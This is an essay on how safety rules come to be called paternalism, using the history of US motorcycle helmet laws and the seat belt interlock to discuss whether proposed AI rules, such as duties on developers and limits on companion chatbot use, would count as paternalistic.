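# How safety measures come to be seen as paternalism, and what that implies for AI regulation

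## What it means to call a safety measure paternalistic

Paternalism is the restriction of a person's choices for that person's own good. Laws that require seat belts in cars or helmets on motorcycles are the textbook examples. New Hampshire is the only U.S. state that does not require adults in the front seat to wear a seat belt, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026), a research body funded by insurers. By contrast, the National Safety Council's *Motorcycle Helmets* (2026) lists only 17 states, plus the District of Columbia, that require all motorcyclists to wear helmets. Another 30 states require helmets only for some riders, and Illinois, Iowa and New Hampshire have no helmet law. Most of those 30 states require helmets only for riders under 18 or under 21, according to IIHS's *Motorcycle helmet use laws* (2026). So in most of the country, a 40-year-old must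 wear a seat belt in the front seat of a car but can usually ride a motorcycle without a helmet.

Seat belt laws and motorcycle helmet laws both protect the person who obeys them, and both are easy to follow. Seat belt laws are more common, even though a crash is more dangerous on a motorcycle than in a car. Legislators now face similar uncertainty about how people will receive rules for artificial intelligence (AI). They are deciding what companies must do before releasing powerful AI systems, and what the public may do with them. Some of those rules will probably come to seem as ordinary as the seat belt, while opponents attack others as elites telling adults how to live. How people see each rule depends partly on what paternalism is, and partly on who makes the accusation and whether anyone believes it.

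### Paternalism and the harm principle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions for paternalism: someone interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and only in the belief that the person will be better off. A universal helmet law interferes with liberty, and does so without the consent of riders who object to it. The third condition is harder to meet because it allows only one reason for interfering, and legislators nearly always have several reasons for a vote.

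Soft paternalism intervenes only where a choice is uninformed or not fully voluntary, while hard paternalism also overrides informed, voluntary choices. In the standard illustration, from the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and nobody present speaks a language in which to warn him. A soft paternalist would grab him, find out whether he knows about the damage, and let him go if he does. A hard paternalist might still hold him back. Soft paternalism could justify a compulsory talk on head injuries for new motorcyclists, or a helmet rule for 16-year-olds, but not a helmet rule for a 40-year-old who knows the injury figures and prefers to ride without one. The partial helmet laws in 30 states come close to what a soft paternalist would enact. A universal law is hard paternalism to the extent that its purpose is the rider's own safety.

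Mill's harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859), holds that society may force a competent adult to do something only to prevent harm to others, never just for the adult's own good. In *Paternalism* (1971), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin found two arguments behind the principle. The first is that people know their own circumstances best, so a government that interferes will usually get things wrong. That prediction may fail in particular cases, and Dworkin thought seat belts might be one, so it supports only a presumption against paternalism. The second argument is that an adult's choice of how to live has value even when the choice is a bad one, and a government that forces the wiser option on someone takes that value away.

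Dworkin accepts some paternalism. Rational people know that they are careless and short-sighted, he argues, and would agree in advance to a few protective rules, much as they buy insurance. He would require the authorities to prove the danger, choose the least restrictive rule that works, and consider how much the rule takes away. Fastening a seat belt does not interfere with driving, whereas a ban on mountaineering would end an activity that may be central to a climber's identity. A helmet falls between the two, since it may seem as minor as a seat belt to a commuter on a scooter but not to someone who rides a motorcycle to feel the open air.

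### Coercion, substituted judgement and insult

People who agree that helmet laws are paternalistic can still disagree about what is wrong with that. Nicolas Cornell's *A Third Theory of Paternalism* (2015) compares three answers.

The simplest account of what is wrong with paternalism is that it coerces people. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein rely on this account when they recommend "nudges", which change how options appear but leave them all open, such as putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. If force is the problem, a nudge should be nearly harmless. Cornell doubts this, and imagines two versions of a story about a woman who works too much. In the first, her husband rearranges her Friday meeting, turns up at her office and more or less drags her off for a weekend's sailing. In the second, he uses no force, but he hides her phone where she is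 likely to forget it, gets their daughter to ring and say she misses her, and is slow to pass on messages from work. He seems to treat her badly only in the second version, even though he uses less force.

A different answer, which Cornell takes from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, is that paternalism is substituted judgement. The paternalist takes over a decision that properly belongs to someone else, believing his own judgement to be better. On this view the wrong lies in the motive, but Cornell uses helmet laws to show that a law may have no single motive. One legislator may vote for the bill because she thinks riders without helmets are irrational, another to save the state money on health care, another because a helmet manufacturer made a generous donation, and another because her constituents like it. People can also be paternalistic by accident. A park ranger who bans climbing on rocks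 to protect lichen may never have thought about climbers, but they could still reasonably complain that she is treating them like children.

Cornell argues that paternalism is wrong in the way that an insult is wrong. By passing a helmet law, a government implies that it knows better than motorcyclists what is good for them, whatever its members intended. The law is insulting even if the government is right, just as a stranger's remark that somebody is overweight is insulting even if it is true. How much a law offends depends largely on whom it targets. Cornell thinks a seat belt law gives little offence because it binds everybody, including the legislators who voted for it. A rule aimed at one group implies that this group cannot manage its own affairs, and it offends more if members already think the government looks down on them.

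Motorcyclists fit that description better than motorists do, so the insult account offers a reason for the American contrast. Coercion and substituted judgement don't, because belt and helmet laws are about equally coercive and both replace the individual's judgement with the state's. But Cornell's work is moral philosophy, and he gathered no evidence on how riders feel. Britain is also a difficult case for his account. The historian Janet Weston (2023), in *Paternalism in Historical Context*, found that the accusation of paternalism became especially disruptive there in the 1970s over seat belt rules, which would bind more people than helmet rules.

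### The social-cost argument

Supporters of helmet laws often try to justify them without paternalism. They argue that self-inflicted injury has social costs because it harms others through medical bills, insurance, lost work and care. If that is right, Mill's own principle permits the law. Dworkin quotes the Rhode Island Supreme Court, which upheld a helmet law on the ground that unprotected riders might become "public charges", and Weston finds that social-cost arguments were influential in Britain too.

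The usual objection is that this argument would justify too much regulation. The same taxpayers and policyholders also pay for mountaineers' rescues and surgery, and for heart treatment for people who live on rich food. *Turbans, paternalism, and the death of liberty*, a post on the Canadian blog In Due Course, complains that such a broad idea of harm would let a government regulate practically anything. *The Case Against Motorcycle Helmet Laws*, from the American libertarian magazine Reason, makes the same point with smoking, drinking and diet, and asks why a state that wants to save on medical expenses does not ban motorcycles entirely.

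Banning riding would save more money than requiring helmets, so anyone who prefers the helmet law must care about something besides money, presumably the rider's life and his freedom to ride. In *Harm and Helmets*, Christensen (2022) similarly argues that social costs justify safety rules only if we add a paternalistic premise. Christensen also denies that people who risk their own safety thereby harm others, and warns that talking about costs encourages the public to blame accident victims.

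Defenders of helmet laws can reply that a helmet is a small burden on riders, while a ban on climbing would stop climbers from climbing at all, so the same medical bill might justify one rule and not the other. This seems reasonable, but it gives up much of what made the appeal to harm to others attractive, which was that it was supposed to settle the matter without anyone having to decide how much a helmet ought to bother a motorcyclist.

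Cornell also thinks the cost defence does not remove the insult. A rule about which side of the road to drive on implies nothing about anyone's judgement, because drivers need to coordinate and none can do that alone. The cost defence still implies that riders choose badly, and it adds that other people mind because they have to pay, which Cornell considers more abrasive.

### Being paternalistic and being called so

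Whether a measure is paternalistic does not depend on whether people call it that. *The Nanny State Debate* (2018), which the legal scholar John Coggon wrote for the Faculty of Public Health, a British professional body, collects examples of misplaced accusations. "Nanny state" is the common British phrase for a government that treats adults as children, and many people credit it to the Conservative politician Iain Macleod, who used it in a 1965 magazine column. The *Sun* newspaper applied it to official guidelines on drinking, which nobody had to follow. In 2018 the climate minister, asked whether cabinet members should set an example by eating less meat, spoke of "the worst sort of Nanny State ever", although the purpose of eating less meat was to cut carbon emissions, not to protect the diners' own health.

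Critics also use the phrase against rules on companies, although the idea of nannying makes sense only for people. Coggon considers many of these accusations incoherent but still effective. The Faculty supports many of the measures under attack, so its view of what is incoherent calls for some caution, but the accusation in the meat example is hard to see as coherent.

Seat belt laws for adult drivers meet the definition of paternalism as well as any helmet law does, yet 49 American states had them in 2022, according to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency.

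Philosophy can therefore help determine whether a measure is paternalistic, but who calls it paternalistic, and whether the public agrees, are questions of political fact. The answers depend in large part on political coding, the process by which the public comes to associate a measure with a group, party or motive and to judge it by that association. If the public sees a bill as the project of a group it dislikes, the bill may seem paternalistic whatever it contains.

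### Whom a rule binds

A bill's contents may still make the charge of paternalism easier or harder to believe, and one likely factor is who has to obey the bill. A user mandate is a rule that the protected person must obey, such as a requirement to wear a helmet. A product mandate is a rule that the manufacturer or developer must obey, such as a requirement to fit airbags. Dworkin alluded to this difference in 1971, when he imagined a law that would make people wear seat belts "as opposed to merely having them installed".

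Only mandates on users are paternalistic in what Dworkin calls the pure sense, where a rule restricts the same people it protects. He describes a ban on making cigarettes as impure paternalism, because it restricts manufacturers to protect smokers, who may know the risk and want to smoke anyway. A ban on releasing pollutants is different, because the neighbours who breathe the pollution never agreed to it. By the same reasoning, an airbag rule is impure paternalism towards a driver who would have preferred a cheaper car. Laws that only require sellers to disclose information are not paternalistic in Dworkin's view, since they leave the buyer free to choose.

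A product mandate can also come to feel like a user mandate. The ignition interlock requirement legally applied to manufacturers, but in practice it also constrained drivers, because their cars would not start until the people in front had fastened their belts.

AI safety requirements divide in the same way. Some are developer duties, which are legal requirements on companies that build AI models. For example, a law might require a company to test whether each new model can help someone produce a biological weapon, and to publish a plan for what it will do if a model can. The law protects the weapon's possible victims, hardly any of whom chose to run the risk. The danger to them is third-party harm, meaning harm to people other than the one making the choice, and the harm principle plainly allows a government to prevent it.

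Other rules might require a government agency to examine and approve each of the most powerful models before the company could sell it. Customers would wait longer, and some would resent it, but the agency would be holding the model back to protect people other than those customers. Critics could fairly object to the delay, or to the power officials would have over a company's fortunes, but neither objection is about paternalism in the strict sense.

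A law could also limit users. Suppose it allowed adults no more than an hour a day with a companion chatbot, a program that plays the part of a friend or partner, to protect them from becoming dependent on it. This would be pure paternalism, because the law restricts the same people it protects, and hard paternalism, because it overrides their choice even if they understand the risk. A universal helmet law is paternalistic in the same way. Of the three AI examples, only this one is paternalistic in the strict sense.

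Whether a rule is paternalistic depends on its purpose as well as on whom it binds. A law against asking a chatbot for help with a cyberattack binds users, but it is not paternalistic, because it protects other people. A duty on developers to make companion chatbots cut adults off after an hour would be impure paternalism, because the government would be restricting users through a company, though users would notice no difference from a direct limit.

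Whether the public and its politicians draw the same lines is an empirical question, and several kinds of evidence bear on it. Legislative history shows who attacked a measure, what they said and who their allies were, but it rarely isolates why a measure failed. Comparisons between countries and between products show whether the same sort of rule provokes the same complaint elsewhere. State statistics show which kinds of state have such laws and how deaths changed after a law did, though states differ in too many ways for a correlation to settle much. Surveys show who accepts a rule, but they are a poor guide to how hard the people who reject it will fight. Experiments that change only a proposal's wording or its sponsor's name come closest to showing cause, although they usually measure opinions only a few minutes later. The political record on AI is the most direct evidence, but it covers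 only a few years.

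## How US motorcycle helmet laws were passed and repealed

The nationwide push for helmet laws came from Congress. In 1966, a year after the consumer advocate Ralph Nader attacked the car industry in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Congress passed the Highway Safety Act, which let the federal government withhold highway money from states that did not meet national safety standards. In 1967, the Secretary of Transportation issued a standard that called for all motorcyclists to wear helmets. Congress never debated the helmet provision, according to *Paternalism and its discontents* (Jones and Bayer, 2007).

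States therefore had a strong reason to comply, whatever their legislators thought of helmets. Only three states had helmet laws in 1966, according to Jones and Bayer. By the end of 1967, 22 states had universal laws, which cover all motorcyclists, and another 14 followed in 1968, as Preusser, Hedlund and Ulmer reported in *Evaluation of Motorcycle Helmet Law Repeal in Arkansas and Texas* (2000). The Transportation Research Board puts the total at 40 by the end of 1969.

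Published counts of states with helmet laws in 1975 range from 47 to 49, mainly because writers count different things. Forty-nine states had passed a helmet law of some kind, and Eltorai, Simon and colleagues accordingly write in *Federally mandating motorcycle helmets in the United States* (2016) that every state but California had one. However, the Illinois Supreme Court had struck down that state's law, which left 48 in force. The Congressional Research Service's 2008 briefing *Motorcycle Safety* gives 47, with California, Illinois and Utah as the exceptions, so Utah presumably had a law that did not cover every rider. The best figure for universal laws, which the federal standard required, is 47.

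### From the courts to Congress

Riders first fought the laws in court, and mostly lost. Between 1968 and 1970, the high courts of 15 states upheld helmet laws against claims that they discriminated against motorcyclists or exceeded the state's powers. In a 1972 Massachusetts case, a rider quoted Mill to a federal court and argued that the law protected nobody but himself. The judges agreed that its only realistic purpose was to prevent head injuries to motorcyclists. But they upheld it on social-cost grounds, because society picks the injured rider up off the highway, treats him in a municipal hospital and may end up supporting his family. The US Supreme Court affirmed the decision. A federal court in Florida relied on a more direct harm to others, reasoning that a flying object might hit a bareheaded rider and make him lose control.

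The Michigan Court of Appeals was the only court besides the Illinois Supreme Court to side with the riders. The state had claimed an interest in keeping its citizens "healthy and self-supporting". The judges answered that this logic "could lead to unlimited paternalism" and would even justify making drivers buckle their seat belts.

Riders did better with legislators, who had to think about their next election, than with courts, which had only to find a legitimate purpose behind a helmet law. California's legislators tried eight times between 1968 and 1975 to introduce a helmet law, and motorcycle groups stopped them each time. In 1973 a councilman in Burbank, near Los Angeles, proposed a local helmet rule after a 15-year-old motorcyclist died. More than 100 riders protested at the hearings, and according to the *Los Angeles Times*, the Hells Angels planned to turn out at least 500 people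 for the vote. The councilman withdrew the proposal.

The national campaign began in October 1971, when *Easyriders*, a magazine for owners of customised motorcycles, asked its readers for $3 each to start an organisation that could lobby in Washington and the state capitals. By the following February the group had members in 44 states and a new name, A Brotherhood Against Totalitarian Enactments, or ABATE. Many chapters have since given the initials a milder meaning, such as American Bikers Aimed Toward Education. The American Motorcycle Association (AMA), which hobbyists founded in 1924, set up its own lobbying arm during the 1970s.

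Riders had defeated the federal penalty by 1977, even though ABATE was a loose movement. That year the magazine and the state leaders were still quarrelling over how to form a national group, according to ABATE of Wisconsin's *Repeals, Disappointment, Protest, distinguish 1977 as pivotal year*.

In 1975 the Secretary of Transportation began proceedings against California, Illinois and Utah, the first serious attempt to enforce the standard. Hundreds of bikers rode around the Capitol that June, and again in September. At House hearings in July, Bruce Davey of ABATE's Virginia chapter accused NHTSA of manipulating its helmet figures and argued that the Constitution protected a citizen's choice of clothing. The constitutional argument was legally weak, but the committee was receptive. James Howard, a New Jersey Democrat, and Bud Shuster, a Pennsylvania Republican, both said they would support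 ending the penalty. In the Senate, Jesse Helms, a conservative Republican, and James Abourezk, a Democrat, introduced a bill, and Alan Cranston, a liberal Democrat, cosponsored it. The Senate voted 52 to 37 for repeal in December 1975, and President Ford signed it into law in May 1976 as part of a large highway bill.

Opposition to helmet laws was only one reason to vote for that bill. Some legislators objected mainly to Washington using highway money to dictate to the states, and Cranston's own state was about to lose funds. Riders made good use of this resentment, which even a senator who thought helmet laws sensible could share. Cycle World's *Up Front* (1976) told its readers that NHTSA had tried the same "financial coercion" on helmets that it had used to impose the 55-mph speed limit.

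### The repeals, and a milder incentive

The 1976 law let states repeal their helmet laws without losing federal money, and many soon did. The Congressional Research Service counts 27 states that had repealed their universal laws by 1979, and Jones and Bayer count 28 by 1980. Many of these states kept a helmet rule for minors. The number and speed of the repeals suggest that federal money, not local conviction, had kept the laws in place.

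Voters may have sided with the riders at this point. In his 2005 Reason article *Freedom Riders*, Jacob Sullum cites a 1978 Harris poll in which 57% of Americans said motorcyclists should be free to ride without helmets, though polls in some states, including Virginia, found majorities for helmet laws. When Harris asked again in 2001, 81% wanted helmets to be compulsory. So the later repeals went against public opinion much more clearly than the first ones did.

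Deaths rose after the repeals, and some states restored their laws in the 1980s. In 1989 Senator John Chafee, a Rhode Island Republican, proposed that the federal government withhold up to 10% of highway aid from any state that did not require both motorcycle helmets and front-seat belts. At a hearing on the proposal, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, compared helmets with compulsory vaccination. James Jeffords, then a Vermont Republican, replied that an unvaccinated person endangers others, whereas a rider without a helmet endangers himself. He asked why lawmakers should not also mandate diets, or armoured suits for motorcyclists, if medical costs were enough to justify a law.

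Congress adopted a weaker version of Chafee's bill in December 1991. It transferred up to 3% of a state's federal highway funds to the state's own safety programme if the state had no universal helmet law. California passed its first universal law the same year. Republicans then won control of Congress, which repealed the helmet incentive in 1995 after heavy lobbying by the Motorcycle Riders Foundation, which represents riders' groups in Washington. Some members of Congress tried and failed to restore the transfer in the 2005 highway legislation.

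Arkansas and Texas repealed their universal helmet laws in 1997, followed by Kentucky in 1998, Louisiana in 1999, Florida in 2000 and Pennsylvania in 2003. All of them kept helmet rules for younger riders. Several also required adults riding without a helmet to carry $10,000 of medical insurance, a concession to the social-cost argument. Louisiana reinstated its universal law in 2004.

### Against the law, not the helmet

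Riders' groups usually defended the right to choose rather than attacking helmets themselves. One of their slogans in the 1970s was "Let those who ride decide", and ABATE's leaflets explained that the group did not advocate riding without a helmet, "only that you have the right to decide". Jones and Bayer liken this to the way abortion-rights campaigners defended a woman's choice and not abortion itself. A legislator could therefore believe everything doctors said about head injuries and still vote for repeal. Stewart McKinney, a Connecticut Republican and keen motorcyclist who introduced the House bill in 1975, summed up his philosophy as "It's my head", though he said he would not ride on a highway without a helmet.

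Not all the groups took this position. The AMA encourages riders to wear helmets and accepts laws that make minors wear them. The Motorcycle Riders Foundation and some ABATE chapters argued that helmets strain the neck and interfere with sight and hearing, although a 1991 federal review of dozens of studies found no evidence for this. James Baxter, a former lobbyist on motorcycle issues, told Sullum that the injury claims "have never been too well documented", but he thought they had helped by giving an excuse to legislators who wanted to be rid of the issue.

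NHTSA, the medical profession, insurers, police organisations and safety groups supported helmet laws. They had better evidence and relied heavily on it, along with the argument about costs. The riders answered that they were insured at about the same rate as everyone else, and that motorcycle crashes accounted for a tiny part of the nation's medical costs. By NHTSA's figures, a universal law in Minnesota would have prevented about a dozen deaths a year. Robert Illingworth, of a riders' group in the state, told a newspaper in 1992 that the dispute concerned "an insignificant amount of money and an insignificant amount of carnage".

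The National Motorists Association, a drivers' group that opposes such mandates, thought slogans about choice sounded weak beside testimony from doctors and insurers. They probably did to committee members weighing the evidence. But most legislators also had to consider how a vote could hurt them politically, and the safety coalition had little to threaten them with.

Riders' groups also tried to limit what NHTSA, home to the government's main experts on road deaths, could do. Since 1998 a federal rule had barred the agency from promoting helmet laws to state and local governments, though it could still study them. Schmitt (2012) found the groups lobbying to keep that rule. They also wanted Congress to stop the agency from paying for roadside checks on motorcyclists.

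### Pennsylvania, 2003

Pennsylvania's legislature repealed the state's universal helmet law in June 2003, after 35 years. In *Repeal of the Pennsylvania motorcycle helmet law* (2010), the trauma surgeon Cherry asks why it did so despite strong evidence that helmets save lives. The American Insurance Association and a council of hospitals in western Pennsylvania had opposed the bill, warning that employers, consumers and health care providers would pay for the repeal.

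The riders were better organised. ABATE had about 7,000 members in Pennsylvania and employed a full-time lobbyist. Each year it held a lobby day at the Capitol and a rally, to which it invited prominent politicians. The state had 755,068 licensed motorcyclists, out of roughly 8.2 million driving licences. Cherry argues that a legislator had little to lose by siding with the riders. Few of the other nine-tenths of licence holders would change their vote over helmets, while a motorcyclist might.

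Cherry may overstate the size of the voting bloc. In a national survey cited by the Congressional Research Service, 51% of motorcyclists favoured universal helmet laws. If Pennsylvania's 755,000 riders held similar views, they were about evenly divided. ABATE's members made up less than 1% of those riders, but they were committed and turned up every year. Legislators may well have thought they spoke for all riders, since nobody came to the Capitol on behalf of the motorcyclists who liked the law.

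The wording of the bill mattered too. Five other states had recently weakened their laws, and safety officials were publicising the deaths that followed. Pennsylvania's campaigners blamed inexperienced riders for many of the crashes, so their bill lifted the helmet requirement only for people aged 21 or over who had either held a motorcycle licence for two years or passed an approved safety course.

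This was a clever compromise because it let legislators vote for both adult freedom and safety. It also follows the logic of soft paternalism. It was a weaker answer to the medical evidence, because experience may help a rider avoid a crash but doesn't protect his head in one.

Cherry's account is a commentary by a doctor on the losing side. He describes the resources of the riders' lobby and infers that they led the legislature to act as it did. That is plausible, but he did not interview legislators or analyse their votes, so he cannot rule out that many of them agreed with ABATE about freedom.

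### Was repeal a Republican cause?

Michigan's history is one test of whether Republicans repealed helmet laws and Democrats defended them. Claims Journal's *State by State Look at Motorcycle and Bicycle Helmet Use Laws* (2013) lists Michigan as the first state to repeal its law, in 1968. The state's appeals court ruled for the riders that same year. Michigan later restored the law, and ABATE spent years trying to get it repealed again.

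Repeal had some support from both parties in Michigan's legislature. In 2008, when Republicans controlled the Senate and Democrats the House, legislators sent the governor a repeal bill that could not have passed without Democratic votes.

Michigan's governors did divide along party lines. Jennifer Granholm, a Democrat, vetoed that bill, as she had vetoed an earlier one. Her Republican successor, Rick Snyder, signed one in April 2012 that let people aged 21 or over ride without a helmet if they carried $20,000 of medical insurance and either had two years' experience or had completed a safety course.

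Late in 2011, during the last campaign, The Washington Times (2011) reported polls in which 80% of Michigan residents supported some kind of helmet rule. It also quoted a *Detroit Free Press* editorial that blamed "a small but vocal minority" for the repeal effort. The polls are weaker evidence of opposition to repeal than they seem, because "some kind of helmet rule" includes a rule for teenagers only, which the law that Snyder signed kept. By this time ABATE no longer argued only for choice, and also claimed that repeal would bring the state $1 billion in economic benefits.

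The federal record is similarly mixed. Republicans and Democrats together ended the penalty in 1976, and Chafee, a Republican, brought a version of it back. A newly Republican Congress repealed that version in 1995. The change in party control may have made a difference, though that Congress was also hostile to federal mandates in general. For most of this history, helmet laws had strong political associations, but with safety officials and Washington more than with either party.

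### Why the riders won

Sullum argues that the riders won because they cared more than anyone else. In 2003 Americans had 5.4 million registered motorcycles and about 136 million cars, yet motorcyclists resisted traffic laws far more effectively than drivers did. Thousands of them went to state capitals, campaigned against legislators who opposed them, and kept returning for decades. A Minnesota legislator whose helmet bill failed called their tactics "not-so-subtle political intimidation". In Florida, ABATE's members rode into the capital without helmets under police escort, then put helmets on to ride out. Motorcycle manufacturers might have supported helmet laws, but they stayed neutral because they did not want to annoy their customers.

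Sullum gives several reasons why opponents of the laws cared so much. Many riders regard motorcycling as a way of life, while most drivers just want to get somewhere. A helmet can be hot and heavy. Enforcement is also more personal than it is for seat belts, because an officer can see a bare head from three blocks away and may make the rider leave the motorcycle and walk, while a driver without a belt can buckle up and carry on. Sullum thinks such encounters confirmed riders' sense of being a picked-on minority. This fits Cornell's claim that a rule offends most when it singles out a group, and it supplies some of the evidence about riders' feelings that Cornell lacked. However, Sullum mostly quotes activists, and half of ordinary motorcyclists apparently supported the laws.

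California does not fit his explanation well, because intense opposition was evidently not enough to get its helmet law repealed. In the 1970s the state had more registered motorcyclists than any other, and a lobby strong enough to defeat eight bills. Yet it has kept its universal law since 1992, despite campaigners like Richard Quigley. When police stopped him in 1999 for riding in a trucker's cap with a plastic disc inside, he spent half an hour arguing that it was a helmet.

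Jones and Bayer put more of the blame on the laws' defenders. They argue that the main purpose of helmet laws was always to protect riders, but supporters kept presenting them as a way to save other people money. Supporters answered their opponents' moral argument about liberty with statistics. Jones and Bayer call the failure to defend the laws successfully and consistently as paternalism "an all but fatal limitation". They want public health officials to say openly that adults sometimes need protection from their own poor judgement, which is already a premise of seat belt laws and tobacco rules.

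Opponents of helmet laws have a point about the cost argument, which even some public health officials disliked. In 1981 Richard Perkins, of New Mexico's health department, called the claim that riding without a helmet reduces other people's freedom "so ridiculous as to be ammunition for the anti-helmet law forces". He noted that rodeo riders and rock climbers did not have to wear helmets. The epidemiologist Susan Baker and her colleague Stephen Teret replied that a policy can be reasonable in one place even if nobody wants to apply it everywhere.

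It is much less clear that candour about paternalism would have worked. Some defenders tried it. In 1987 the chief of neurosurgery at a Houston hospital wrote in a medical journal that a civilised society sometimes protects a person "from himself as well", and Texas repealed its universal law ten years later. One editorial is too little to judge by, but Jones and Bayer offer no American case in which an openly paternalistic argument saved a helmet law. Weston records that British politicians argued as early as 1956 over whether to "protect the fool from his own folly". Britain later adopted a lasting helmet law, but its riders had no organisation like ABATE.

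Jones and Bayer also see laws that cover only minors as an opening for universal laws, since legislators who pass them have accepted that helmets work and that the state may protect people from misjudgement. Safety campaigners can't rely much on this argument, because the AMA also accepts laws for minors, on the ground that young riders may lack the maturity to make an informed decision. That reason is soft paternalism, which doesn't support a universal law.

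Case histories are not enough to decide between the two explanations. Cherry, Sullum, and Jones and Bayer all start from repeals that happened and look for causes in what came before. Showing that organised riders brought about repeal would require comparing those states with others where riders lobbied equally hard and lost, and allowing for differences in how many people rode and how much local politicians resented Washington. Jones and Bayer's explanation is even harder to test, because it depends on the effect of a campaign that hardly anyone ran. Both explanations could also be right, since a legislator under pressure from riders had less reason to resist if the law's supporters would not say what it was for.

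### The 17 states that remain

Twenty states had universal helmet laws in 2007. Michigan ended its universal law in 2012. Missouri did the same in 2020, exempting insured riders aged 26 or over, and Nebraska in 2024, exempting riders aged 21 or over who have taken a safety course. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia still have universal laws. The states are Alabama, California, Georgia, Louisiana, Maryland, Massachusetts, Mississippi, Nevada, New Jersey, New York, North Carolina, Oregon, Tennessee, Vermont, Virginia, Washington and West Virginia.

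In January 2007, more than 100 Nebraska motorcyclists went to the state Capitol to support exempting riders aged 21 and over from the helmet law, according to Insurance Journal (2007). They had already failed several times, but hoped that 22 new senators would see the matter differently. The legislature passed an exemption at that age 16 years later. The Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 397*, from 2025, would likewise have exempted some riders aged 21 and over. Campaigners can lose this kind of vote many times and still succeed by winning once, because only a few states have restored a universal law after repealing it.

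The campaign has also returned to Congress. In August 2026 Representative Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin and Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana, both Republicans, were promoting the Ride in Freedom Act, which would bar the District of Columbia from requiring helmets. Carscoops' *A Harley-Riding Congressman Is Trying To Kill D.C.'s Helmet Rule* (2026) reports that Van Orden rides a Harley-Davidson and that his spokeswoman said he regards a motorcycle as "a symbol of freedom". She called the capital "an important place to start" a discussion of helmet mandates across the country. She pointed out in NOTUS's *Home Rule Meets Helmets* that the federal government had been involved in helmet rules since the Highway Safety Act.

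In the 1970s riders complained that Washington was overriding the states. The new bill would have Congress override a local government, which has given the safety coalition a new argument based on self-government. Jalopnik's *Republican Plan To Ban DC Helmet Laws First Step Toward Rolling Back* (2026) emphasises that neither sponsor represents the city's residents. In November the National Consumers League (2026) and 30 other organisations, including hospitals, medical societies and some motorcycle groups, urged congressional leaders to reject the repeal. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Congress Should Oppose Bills That Would Repeal Motorcycle Helmet Requirement in DC* (2026) gives the usual figures on deaths and adds that Congress should not deny the District's elected government the authority to protect residents and visitors.

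## How US seat belt laws met resistance and survived

American drivers also defeated a federal safety rule in the 1970s. Motorcyclists took nine years to get rid of the penalty for states without helmet laws, but drivers took only 14 months to get rid of the ignition interlock, which kept unbelted people from starting their cars. Yet ten years later states began to pass seat belt laws and, after some early repeals, the laws lasted.

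### The ignition interlock

Manufacturers had to put belts in every new car from 1968, but few people wore them. NHTSA therefore wanted passive restraints, at the time mostly airbags, which protect people without any action on their part. In April 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of the Ford Motor Company complained to President Nixon about safety rules, and Nixon sent word to his Secretary of Transportation to stop the airbag requirement. Albaum (2005), in *Safety Sells*, uses White House papers and sworn testimony to reconstruct what followed. That October NHTSA postponed the requirement from 1973 to 1975 and in the meantime let manufacturers install interlocks, which Ford had repeatedly recommended to the agency that year. Albaum was once a director of IIHS, which campaigned for airbags, but he reports no direct evidence that the interlock was the White House's idea.

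The interlock used one sensor to detect weight on the seat and another to detect the belt, and it let the engine start only if the person sat down before buckling up. It required this order because drivers had learned to silence the buzzers in earlier cars by leaving the belt permanently buckled behind them or tying a knot in it, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004).

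NHTSA had no research on interlocks when it proposed the rule. It later paid for one study, in rental cars. People used belts on 56% of trips with an interlock, about 50% with a buzzer and light, and 23% with neither. The interlock was not significantly better than the buzzer, and a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car. General Motors, Chrysler and American Motors asked NHTSA to drop the interlock because they doubted its reliability. The agency went ahead, and from August 1973 every new car needed either an interlock or passive restraints.

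The device annoyed even people who liked seat belts. A former Ford employee recalls in The Detroit Bureau, a car industry news site, that a bag of groceries or a dog on the front seat could stop the car from starting. He had worn a belt for years, but he had to lean out of the door to reverse down his curving driveway. So each morning he fastened the belt to start the engine, unfastened it to back out, and fastened it again at the road.

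Belt use rose sharply at first. In a survey at 138 sites in six metropolitan areas, 59% of drivers in 1974 cars with interlocks wore belts, compared with 28% in 1973 cars with buzzers. For lap and shoulder belts worn together, the figures were 48% and 7%. But owners soon disabled the system, often with help from mechanics, and belt use in 1974 models had fallen to 29.2% in a later survey reported by the trade magazine Automotive Fleet.

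By October 1973 NHTSA had received more than 400 letters about the interlock, and estimated that over 98% were hostile. Jerry Mashaw, a Yale law professor, said in *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire* (Roos, 2020) that Congress got more mail about it than about the "Saturday Night Massacre", when Nixon had the Watergate special prosecutor dismissed. In a 1974 column, *Auto Seat Belts*, the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly wrote that her teenage sons had disabled the interlock in her new car after two weeks. She thought the dashboard light that told her to buckle up was "harmless and probably helpful", but she would not let "Big Brother in Washington" decide whether her car started. She wrote that people without belts endanger only themselves.

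Schlafly objected to coercion, since she accepted a reminder but not a command. Her complaint fits poorly with Cornell's view that paternalistic rules offend most when they single out a group, because the interlock applied to practically everyone who bought a new car, including members of Congress, and still infuriated them.

The interlock's political associations had little to do with its origins. Ford had promoted it, and Ralph Nader had attacked the airbag delay that allowed for it. But when the 1974 models arrived, the publisher of Automotive Fleet predicted in *Screw Nader* (1973) that fleet managers would soon be repeating his headline.

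In August 1974 Louis Wyman, a New Hampshire Republican, proposed an amendment to forbid the interlock requirement. The House of Representatives approved it by 339 votes to 49 after a debate in which members spoke of stranded motorists and freedom of choice. In the Senate, James Buckley, a conservative Republican, and Thomas Eagleton, a liberal Democrat, led the opposition to the requirement together and won by 64 to 21. Iacocca and the head of General Motors also called for ending the requirement. Some congressional staff believed that Ford had written Wyman's amendment, according to Mother Jones' *Ultimate Fix* (1977).

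On 28 October 1974, President Gerald Ford signed a law that barred NHTSA from requiring seat belt interlocks or continuous buzzers and gave Congress 60 days to overturn any future airbag rule. NHTSA instead required a chime and light lasting four to eight seconds. In a test at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers with the eight-second version buckled up, compared with 12.8% of those with no reminder. Later in 1974, Congress also scrapped a bonus for states that passed seat belt laws.

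### Safer cars or better-behaved drivers

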